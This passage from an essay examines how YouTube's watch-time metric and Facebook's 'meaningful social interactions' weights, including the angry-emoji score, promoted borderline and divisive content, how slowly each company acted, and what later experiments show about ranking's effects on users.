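One former executive also told Bloomberg that company lawyers had advised staff outside the moderation teams not to look for questionable videos. The lawyers worried that knowing about such videos would weaken YouTube's legal position. If that is accurate, the company was discouraging its own staff from noticing problems. The advice was never in writing, so outsiders have only the former executive's account of it.

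YouTube disputed much of this. A spokeswoman said that extreme content generally did not perform well, and that in late 2016 the company had added to its recommender a measure of "social responsibility" that took account of shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube would not say how much difference the measure had made.

YouTube's first big scandal of this kind was over children's videos. Toy Freaks, a channel on which a father filmed his daughters, sometimes while they were vomiting or in extreme pain, had over eight million subscribers. Staff knew about videos like these, which a former employee called an "open secret". YouTube removed the channel in November 2017, amid a surge of press coverage and an advertiser boycott. It isn't clear how many of its viewers disliked it, and they may have been too young to complain or to know that they should.

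By 2018 critics outside the company were studying the recommender too. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube recommendations, ran a website, AlgoTransparency, that showed what kinds of videos YouTube was recommending. WBUR (2019) directed listeners to the site and reported that, of the billion hours people spent on YouTube each day, 700 million went to recommended videos. In May 2019, Thomas (2019) argued publicly, in *Was this Google Executive deeply misinformed or lying*, that a system built to maximise watch time will favour videos that convince people the rest of the media is lying, because those people will then watch more YouTube. This mechanism is plausible, but audits have disagreed on whether the recommender radicalised many people.

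### The correction of January 2019

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules ("borderline" videos) or that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting fake miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. The change began in the United States and, the company said, would apply to less than 1% of videos. These videos would stay on the site, and people could still find them by searching or subscribing. YouTube had rejected essentially the same proposal from Zunger at least two years earlier.

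Kelleher (2019) noted in *Up Next* that BuzzFeed had published a long article on YouTube's recommendations the day before the announcement. YouTube could hardly have prepared the whole change overnight, but the article may have led it to announce the change sooner.

To find borderline videos, YouTube has outside evaluators watch videos and give up to nine opinions on each, with doctors judging medical claims. It then trains a program to imitate these judgments and applies it to the rest of the site. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, which describes the procedure, reported in December 2019 that Americans were spending an average of 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure compares four weeks that autumn with January, when the company had started to act.

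In June the company had announced an earlier figure, a fall of over 50%, but copies of the announcement differ on what fell. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reports a fall in watch time, while Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), on its Indian blog, reports a fall in the number of views. The two falls needn't be equal, because twenty people who each give up after a minute add twenty views but no more watch time than one person who stays for twenty minutes. Thompson (2020), in *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories*, points out that nobody can check the company's claims, because it won't release the data.

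Outside evidence suggests that YouTube's recommendations changed. Researchers who examined eight million recommendations found that YouTube suggested conspiracy videos up to 10% of the time in late 2018 and about 3% of the time by June 2019, according to Skepchick's *Is YouTube Winning the Fight Against Conspiracy Theorists?* (2020). They counted recommendations, not minutes watched, and the June figure can't show that the improvement lasted. Still, the drop is hard to explain if YouTube's change did nothing.

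YouTube made this repair without accepting that explanation of the fault. In his history, Goodrow denies that borderline videos are more engaging than others on average, and says that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than most. He adds that when YouTube demoted tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. This is good evidence against the idea that outrage always increases watch time. But a recommender chooses videos for each viewer separately. If 99 viewers in a hundred find flat-earth videos ridiculous and the other will watch them for hours, a system that predicts each person's viewing time will recommend them to that one viewer, and their average watch time will still look low.

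YouTube is more willing to accept that watch time is a poor proxy. Goodrow writes that "not all watchtime is equal" and admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, trains a model to predict how others would rate them, and counts watch time as valued only if the video gets four or five stars. YouTube's Todd Beaupré more recently told an interviewer that the company doesn't want to assume all time is valuable, PPC Land reports.

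Whether watch time did serious harm is still in dispute. In February 2026, a lawyer for a young woman who had used YouTube since she was six questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour goal before a Los Angeles jury. Goodrow said that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time", according to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. The jury found YouTube and Meta liable. MyNewsLA's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports that both companies then asked for a new trial, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube appealed in July. The case concerns compulsive viewing rather than conspiracy theories, but both complaints are about the metric YouTube adopted in 2012.

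### Did annoyance make the difference?

The lags at YouTube look like this when measured from the adoption of each target.

| Stage | Clicks, from February 2011 | Borderline videos, from March 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Within 7 months | By 2016, so within 5 years |
| Attribution | 7 months | In part by 2016, so within 5 years |
| Public acceptance by YouTube | 18 months | Not in full |
| Repair | 13 months | Begun after 6 years and 10 months |

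The figures in the second column depend heavily on the start date. If the trouble began with the 2015 neural network rather than the 2012 switch, staff noticed it within two years and YouTube began to repair it within four. The gap between the two faults would remain but be much narrower, especially at the first stage. Staff may also have raised the problem earlier than anyone has reported.

Part of the gap arose because clickbait annoys viewers. A misleading thumbnail disappoints almost everyone who clicks on it within seconds, so viewing data was bound to expose the problem. Someone who believes a conspiracy film feels no such disappointment, which made it harder to find a better metric. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that YouTube had introduced "quality watch time" within the previous two years to reward videos that did more than keep people on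 their phones, but in April 2019 it was still deciding what counted as quality. Asking viewers wouldn't have settled this, because they often approved of the videos that worried critics. The Stanford researcher Becca Lewis told Bergen and Shaw that recent videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than thirty likes for every dislike.

Goodrow, writing from inside YouTube, also concedes that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the earth is flat. This is why YouTube dealt with clickbait by using better evidence of what viewers wanted, but dealt with flat-earth videos by letting evaluators overrule what some viewers wanted.

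But many people did dislike what watch time was promoting. According to Goodrow, YouTube's surveys found that most viewers didn't want borderline videos in their recommendations and that many found them upsetting. The company's own engineers had a name for the problem. None of this affected the number that YouTube was trying to raise. When a viewer skips a conspiracy film, the system loses only one click, but a viewer who loves it may add hours of watch time. Clickbait was easier to detect because the disappointed viewers were the ones whose clicks made up the score, so the team only had to look at how long they stayed.

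The two faults also differed in how repairing them was likely to affect the business. Watch time was expected to bring more advertising than clicks, so Goodrow was proposing something that the business would want anyway. Zunger wanted to withhold videos that people were watching, at a time when the company was trying to reach a billion hours of watch time. Bloomberg's sources say that managers held back for fear of reducing engagement, although YouTube denies that it put engagement first. Watch time rose in the tabloid experiment, which suggests that such a fear could be mistaken, but the fear would still have been a reason to reject Zunger's proposal in 2016.

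We can't tell from these two cases which difference mattered more, because the fault that annoyed its audience was also the one that was profitable to repair. In a third case, Facebook's users complained about clickbait and the company agreed with them in 2014, but it was still making repairs in 2017. Annoyance can help people notice a fault, but Facebook still needed to recognise bad headlines in a way that their writers couldn't easily evade. At YouTube, the longest documented delay over borderline videos came after Zunger had noticed the fault and proposed a remedy.

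## When did Facebook learn that its ranking rewarded anger, and when did it act?

On 11 January 2018, a year before YouTube began to correct the faults of watch time, Facebook said that its News Feed would favour posts that got friends and relatives talking to each other. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, told CNN that the company was slightly overvaluing how long people stayed and undervaluing how much they interacted. Facebook called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. By the end of 2018, its own data scientists were warning that MSI rewarded posts that started fights.

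Outsiders know about those warnings because Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. The Wall Street Journal published the first stories in September 2021. Haugen's lawyers gave redacted copies of the documents to Congress, and a group of news organisations obtained those copies.

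Facebook objected that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions about the company (Fortune, 2021). The objection has some merit, because staff at a large company make many gloomy predictions, and selecting the ones that came true makes the staff look better at predicting than they were. The objection matters less for the weights and dates, which come from Facebook's own planning notes.

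### How Facebook chose the points

Facebook publicly gave only one of its two reasons for the change. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends, and told users to expect to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from internal documents that staff were also worried because likes, comments and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. People had been writing fewer personal posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

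The News Feed team settled on the new goal in November 2017 and wanted a formula by the end of the year. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note of 21 December about how to use "rigorous research and science" to set the weights in "a little over one month". To choose them, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found it meaningful to give and to receive. It also used experiments that had given some people's posts a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write in response to each kind of feedback.

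The resulting scale for the first half of 2018 was:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. (Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies but agree on the rest.) Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, nine times as much as an ordinary like before this adjustment.

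Both kinds of evidence were about the people who write posts. The survey covered giving and receiving feedback, and the experiments measured whether feedback made people post more. Neither measured whether readers were glad to see the posts that collected the most comments. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research institute, raised a similar criticism with Metz, pointing out that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

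This gap does little damage among friends, since someone who gets thirty comments on a wedding photo is probably pleased. But thirty comments on a newspaper's post about immigration may be a quarrel, and MSI rewarded quarrels just as Twitter's weight on replies did.

Facebook disputes that it was careless. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken account of likes, comments and shares. She said that the change was based on a good deal of internal and external research and that the company had run three tests on some of its users before the launch, with the scale at different strengths. Those signals were not new, but Zuckerberg himself had called the shift a "major change", as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin recall in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

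The tests are a better defence, but they would have struggled to catch how publishers later adapted to the ranking. When only a small share of users have a new ranking, a newspaper's traffic hardly changes, so it has no reason to change its headlines. Publishers start to adapt once everyone has the new ranking, after the test has ended.

### What the emoji weights did

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions alongside the like button in 2016: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 its ranking counted each one, including "angry", as five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article that traced the weights through Haugen's documents. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than tapping "like", so it shows that the post made a stronger impression.

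The invented example below shows how the changing weights would have affected two posts. Both come from friends, so closeness gives neither an advantage. In one, a friend says she has passed her driving test, and the post gets 60 likes and 4 "love" reactions. In the other, a friend repeats a false rumour that the council will ban barbecues, and the post gets 20 likes and 16 angry faces.

| Weights | Driving test | Barbecue rumour |
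|---|---|---|
| All emojis 5 (from 2017) | 80 | 100 |
| All emojis 4 (2018) | 76 | 84 |
| All emojis 1.5 (2020) | 66 | 44 |
| "Love" 2, "angry" 0 (autumn 2020) | 68 | 20 |

The post about the driving test gets 64 responses and the rumour gets 36, but the rumour ranks first under any emoji weight above about 3.3. The 2018 cut in emoji weight narrowed the rumour's lead, but the rumour still ranked first.

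Comments could matter much more. Suppose the rumour also provokes five significant comments among friends. On the early 2018 scale, these add 150 points and bring the rumour's score to 250. Setting "angry" to zero would then remove 80 points and leave the rumour with 170, more than twice the score of the driving-test post. The weight on comments probably did more to reward arguments than the emoji weight, which was the easiest part of the formula to criticise.

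The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Post's emphasis on anger. It pointed out that all the emojis had the same weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on the feed. Merrill and Oremus cite a 2020 document that supports this, with weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. At five points each, love would have contributed 55 billion points a week and anger about 2 billion.

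This is good evidence that anger didn't drive the whole feed. It doesn't show that the weight on angry reactions was harmless, because those reactions were concentrated on particular posts and raised them above others.

Users could also make the problem worse by reacting with the angry face to posts they disliked. Zuckerberg once suggested in a public reply that people use it that way, but the ranking system counted the reaction as a sign that they wanted more of the same. Shlegeris expected people to notice when a system gives them something they don't want. Here, users could notice and still reinforce the problem when they tried to object.

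### The first signs of trouble

In late 2017, before the new formula went live, an employee asked whether weighting reactions at five times a like would fill the feed with controversial posts rather than agreeable ones (Nieman Lab, 2021). A colleague replied, "It's possible." The employee was predicting an effect that nobody had yet seen, so this exchange does not count as noticing it.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, months after the launch, and found that many thought their feeds had got worse, Hagey and Horwitz report. But tests that August showed that MSI had slowed the fall in comments and had mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. A manager who looked only at engagement would therefore have judged the change a success.

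People who posted for a living could see the ranking's effects more clearly, because they could compare their own posts. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on animals and self-care were struggling. Peretti blamed MSI by name and said his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but he had identified the right part of the system without access to the formula.

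Others noticed a change but explained it differently. Leading Republicans met Facebook executives in June 2018 to complain about the new ranking. One of them, Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign, later said that talk of a "healthy" feed was a cover for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos. If Parscale was right, Facebook would have needed to make quite different changes than if Peretti was right.

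Facebook's researchers soon checked Peretti's complaint against their own data. In a November 2018 memo called "Does Facebook reward outrage?", one of them reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks on the link when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and websites. Metz's account doesn't rule out that important or alarming news attracts both clicks and angry comments. But the researcher concluded that Facebook's incentives would lead some publishers to make money at the expense of their readers' well-being.

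### Parties that said they had turned negative

MSI seems to have changed what people wrote as well as what they saw. Publishers and political parties could adapt to it without knowing the formula, because they could see how many shares posts got.

Facebook staff heard about this in person on a research trip to Europe, which they wrote up in April 2019. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but "you use what works". The researchers reported similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policies to get more attention on Facebook.

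Parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own negativity, and outside data only partly support their account. Stars and Stripes (2021), reprinting a Washington Post report from Warsaw, describes an analysis by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. Before 2018, both positive and negative posts by the main Polish parties did well. Afterwards, negative posts were more likely to be shared widely. But the opposition party Civic Platform seems to have turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing party's main page became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages and said much of the fighting took place elsewhere.

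The evidence is therefore fairly good that Facebook's users began to reward negative posts more, and weaker that parties became nastier as a result. Even the change in users' behaviour doesn't prove that the formula was responsible, since Polish politics was bitter for other reasons. Facebook's spokespeople argued more broadly that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to the claim that MSI caused polarisation, which outside researchers have since studied in experiments, but not to Peretti's narrower claim that the formula favoured divisive posts.

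In 2019 Facebook's researchers found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. They also concluded that political figures were using the angry reaction as a weapon. By then the company had its staff's prediction of the fault, a survey of dissatisfied users, complaints from several countries, and data linking a specific ranking weight to specific kinds of bad post.

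### The cuts to the angry face

Facebook first responded in April 2019 by introducing a way to demote posts that drew an unusual amount of anger, leaving the weight unchanged. Merrill and Oremus could not tell from the documents where the company used it or whether it helped. A demotion might halve a post's score, which was enough for an average post with a score of a few hundred. But a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

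In July 2019, staff began circulating a proposal to cut the value of several emojis to that of a like, or to zero. A later version kept "love" and "sad" at four points because they seemed safer. The worldwide change was stopped at the last minute. An employee later explained that the company had, out of caution, chosen not to treat different emotions differently. The caution had some merit. Some staff argued that anger could be essential to protests against corrupt governments, and a company that marks down anger is making a kind of political judgement. But Facebook had also made a judgement when it counted an angry face as four likes, because it assumed that every strong reaction was a good sign.

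Facebook lowered the weights in 2020. According to Merrill and Oremus, further research had found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook first cut the weight of every emoji reaction to 1.5. In September it announced internally that "angry" would drop to zero around 1 October, while "love" and "sad" would count for two. Metz quotes a planning document from that July, when the weights were not yet publicly known, in which staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 was "more externally defendable".

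After Facebook stopped giving points for anger, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. One document recorded no effect on user activity. This is the most awkward result for Facebook, because it suggests that the company could have made the change earlier with little loss of activity. The change may not fully explain these results, since the same update included several others, such as no longer counting one-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. Still, the lack of effect on activity fits the weekly totals. Anger supplied only a small share of all points, so removing it could hardly change the feed as a whole, but it could greatly affect the posts that depended on it.

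### Reshares took longer

Staff also tried to fix what Facebook called "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that helped posts travel through long chains of strangers. If someone's aunt reshared a post, the system estimated how many people further down the chain would comment on it or share it again, and a high estimate moved the post up that person's feed. People could therefore be shown a post that didn't interest them, partly because it was likely to provoke strangers.

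In April 2019, a data scientist proposed that Facebook reduce the spread of reshared posts among people who neither knew nor followed the original author. Early tests showed that weakening downstream MSI for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her notes of the meeting, he was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

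His condition protected MSI, a proxy that Facebook had adopted to improve people's well-being and keep them coming back. According to a November 2019 research note that Metz describes, the ranking team had concluded early that year that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits. Well over a year after that conclusion, a proposed repair still had to avoid lowering the MSI score. This is a fairly small but clear case of the failure Christiano describes, in which measurable goals displace the things they stood for.

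In August 2021, three years and seven months after the launch, Facebook partly accepted the fault. It announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking the feed, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. That autumn, the social media chief of Confederation, a far-right Polish party that had benefited from what he called a "hate algorithm", said he had not noticed much effect from the changes.

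### When the public found out

Counting from January 2018, Facebook took about six months to notice the problem, if the summer surveys qualify as noticing, and about ten months to trace it to its ranking, if the November memo marks that point. It took two years and eight months to fix how it weighted the angry face, or about three years or more counting from 2017, when the emojis were first worth five likes. It began to fix how it weighted reshares after a little over two years, and that fix was still partial when the Journal published its story.

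During this time, outsiders who studied Facebook had noticed the anger and had a good idea of its cause. A 2019 report, cited by Nieman Lab, found that divisive subjects had risen on Facebook after the MSI change and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. In May 2020 the Journal revealed that executives had largely shelved earlier research into how the site divided people, according to Geek News Central's *Facebook Executives Dismissed Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020).

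They lacked the weights and the internal results, which became public in September and October 2021, about a year after Facebook had set the angry emoji's weight to zero. This order of events is a problem for both Wentworth's argument and Shlegeris's. Users and publishers noticed early, as Shlegeris would expect, but the company went on rewarding anger for two more years. When it did fix the emoji weight, it acted largely on its own researchers' evidence, before the public knew the weight existed.

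Facebook told the news site Mashable that it was weighting reactions "a little more than likes". Someone outside the company who suspected in 2017 that an angry reaction counted for much more than a like could not have checked.

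## Is it established that engagement ranking harms people?

In October 2021, while newspapers were publishing stories from Haugen's documents, Vendrov and Nixon admitted that they had overstated their case against recommender systems. They had written in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, that systems optimised for clicks and time spent were "extremely addictive" and damaged relationships, thinking and politics. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, looked at the four sources they linked to. Two were news articles, which he didn't count as evidence. Another was a paper on what users believe about Facebook's algorithm. The last did suggest that phones reduce people's mental capacity, but Shah asked why the effect should be attributed to recommender systems when email could just as easily be the cause.

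Shah was not convinced either way about whether there was a major problem. Vendrov and Nixon conceded the point and added a note to their essay calling the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative".

If Shah's doubts are right, feeds are a poor precedent for the slow detection of harm, because the years YouTube and Facebook took to act might show only that companies respond slowly to unfounded warnings.

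Critics often combine three claims that need different evidence. Ranking may promote posts that users wouldn't endorse, it may change people's opinions or how they feel about one another, and it may make people unhappy or ill. Facebook's researchers had internal evidence about the kinds of post its ranking favoured, but the company decided what they studied and what anyone else could see. Most of the independent experiments came after Shah's comment.

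### Do people want the posts that ranking promotes?

A person who follows many angry politicians will see angry tweets whether or not an algorithm ranks the feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each participant to separate the algorithm's choices from the user's. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order.

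The table gives the difference between ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings of the chronological tweets spread around their average. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average ranked tweet at about the 68th percentile of chronological tweets.

| What participants rated | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
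| Anger the writer expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked timeline also had more partisan tweets and more hostility between political camps (0.24 in both cases), and its tweets left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17).

The small positive figure for all tweets gives some support to Twitter's claim in 2019 that ranking left people more satisfied. The negative figure for political tweets is awkward for Twitter, whose own randomised tests had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their timeline. Those tests measured time across the whole timeline, so they don't show that people spent extra time on political tweets they didn't want. The extra time may have gone to tweets they were happy to see, such as jokes or tweets about football.

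Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline made of the tweets that each person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A reader who enjoys watching opponents get insulted, and would say so the next morning, has not been exploited. The opponents may still be worse off. So a feed could satisfy everyone who reads it and still do harm, and asking users what they want would not reveal the problem. (The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so it can't show whether people would have welcomed polite tweets from the other side.)

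The participants were paid survey-takers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet, including many they would ordinarily have scrolled past. The comparison with the chronological timeline probably understates the algorithm's effect, because the algorithm influences that timeline too. People follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and writers learn to produce what it rewards.

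In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that X's ranked feed also favoured engaging posts that summer. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from political activists were more common in the ranked feed, and posts from news organisations were less than half as common. They didn't ask whether people wanted those posts, so Milli and colleagues' ratings remain the better evidence on what users endorse.

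### Does ranking change people's politics?

The largest experiment on this question took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. Guess and colleagues reported the results in 2023, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* People with chronological feeds used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political posts, but their political attitudes and feelings about the other party did not detectably change.

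A moderate effect would have shown up in a sample of that size. But Facebook had introduced temporary emergency measures around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that these measures had reduced misinformation in the ranked feeds that the experiment used for comparison. The participants were therefore giving up an unusually restrained version of Facebook's ranking. This criticism mainly weakens the conclusions about misinformation, but it also makes it harder to assume that the result on attitudes would hold in an ordinary month.

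Testing an algorithm by removing it may also miss the lasting effects it has already had. Suppose that over several years a ranked feed introduces a man to thirty political accounts, and he follows them all. If researchers then switch him to a chronological feed, he will still see those accounts every day, so his opinions may not change back even if the algorithm shifted them in the first place.

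Gauthier and colleagues tested this with X users in the United States whom they recruited through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, which is the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, so they could measure the effects of switching from ranked to chronological and the reverse.

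Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, much as at Facebook, but turning it on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

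The accounts people followed may explain the lopsided result. Of those who stayed on the chronological feed, 8% followed a conservative account, compared with 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed. If the people who switched had gone back to a chronological feed, about 60% more of the posts in their feeds would have come from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who never left.

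This makes the Facebook result much less reassuring, because an experiment that only turns ranking off can miss a lasting effect of turning it on. But the X result doesn't show that Facebook's ranking had such an effect. People who had deliberately avoided X's algorithm may also react to it differently from other people. Gauthier and colleagues still found the imbalance after adjusting for age, education and other known differences, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The shift also seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, and X under Elon Musk is not a typical platform.

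It also isn't obvious that the shift was harmful. Conservatives might say that the feed showed people good arguments they had been missing, and the experiment can't distinguish that from manipulation. It does show that a feed's selection of posts can change opinions on current events within seven weeks.

### Hostile posts and feelings about the other party

A feed that makes people dislike their neighbours is easier to call harmful. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X in the summer of 2024, without X's help. As feeds loaded, their browser extension reordered the posts shown to Democrats and Republicans. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. In one experiment, the extension moved posts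 with at least four of these signs far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it added more such posts.

After three days of ordinary use, Piccardi and colleagues rearranged participants' feeds for a week so that some people saw fewer hostile posts and others saw more. Participants then rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The 1,256 people who finished the study included comparison groups whose feeds were not rearranged. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.11 points warmer than their comparison group, and seeing more made them 2.48 points cooler. The researchers note that this is as large as about three years of the long-run change in how Americans feel about the other party.

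The effect is less certain than that comparison suggests. The researchers measured it the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long it lasted. The plausible range for the warming ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. Still, the two experiments found similar effects in opposite directions, which would be a surprising coincidence if hostile posts had no influence.

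Gauthier and colleagues found no such change in feelings when they turned on X's whole algorithm. The results are compatible because the extension made a much more targeted change. It removed more than nine-tenths of hostile posts, which had made up about a tenth of what participants saw. X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once, and there is no reason to think it changes the share of hostile posts by nearly as much.

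Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An algorithm might therefore promote hostility mainly because it promotes politics. If so, a company could demote the worst posts without losing much engagement. The experiment gives some support to this, because seeing less hostility did not significantly change how often people visited, how long they spent on the site or the rate at which they liked posts. This fits Facebook's experience when it stopped counting the angry face. But the share of posts that people reshared fell from 0.74% to 0.46% in the group that saw less hostility. Reshares were so rare that this may be due to chance, though a company that depends on engagement would want to be sure of that.

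Participants' accounts of the study are relevant to Shlegeris's expectation that users will notice a system's faults. When asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. The 74% includes the comparison groups, who had nothing to notice, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the other participants would have found the reranking hard to notice, because they didn't know which posts had been moved down. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users basically can't notice it.

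All of these experiments changed some people's feeds and left everyone else's alone. Like Facebook's tests before the launch of MSI, they can't measure how publishers and parties adapt once a ranking changes for everyone. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 experiment. If ranking affects politics mainly by changing what people write, then it has already affected both the treated users and the comparison group, and the experiment will show a small effect or none. This gap in the evidence also means that the best available method can't refute the theory of widespread harm, so people who rely on the theory should say what other evidence would change their minds.

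### Did YouTube lead people to extreme videos?

Studies of what people actually watched on YouTube gave little support to many critics' fear that its recommendations drew ordinary viewers down a "rabbit hole" from mild videos to extreme ones. Milli and colleagues review this research and write that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) analysed the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Viewers of far-right channels were a small and stable share of people who watched news on YouTube. The researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing, which seemed to reflect tastes people also showed elsewhere on the web. Three of the four years came before YouTube changed its recommendations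 in January 2019, so that change can't explain most of this result.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues combined surveys with browsing records from 1,181 people in 2020. Most viewing of extreme channels came from a small group who already held strong racial and gender resentments. People who didn't subscribe to such channels rarely saw recommendations for them. The researchers acknowledged that a change YouTube made in 2019 might be one reason.

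Liu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube with real videos and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, some of whom were given politically slanted recommendations. The recommendations barely changed participants' views on policy. But participants used the site only briefly, and critics of YouTube were worried about the effects of months of viewing.

Together these studies make it unlikely that YouTube radicalised a large share of its audience, but they are less able to rule out a rare effect. If recommendations drew in one viewer in ten thousand, that would be 200,000 people among two billion users. A panel of 300,000 would include only about thirty of them, and they would be hard to distinguish from people who went looking for the videos.

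The studies also concentrated on politics, and measuring whether people become more right-wing can miss other harms, such as belief in a miracle cure. The drop in conspiracy recommendations after YouTube's 2019 change doesn't show how many people such videos had hurt.

### Does it make people unhappy?

In the most direct experiments on wellbeing, researchers pay people to stop using a platform. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) reports an experiment on about 1,700 American Facebook users, in which a random group was paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The paid group's reported wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. After the payments stopped, they still used Facebook less than before, which suggests that some had been using it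 more than they liked.

Larger trials before the 2020 election found smaller gains in emotional state. People who stopped using Facebook for six weeks improved by about 0.06 standard deviations relative to people who stopped for only one week. For Instagram, the difference was about 0.04.

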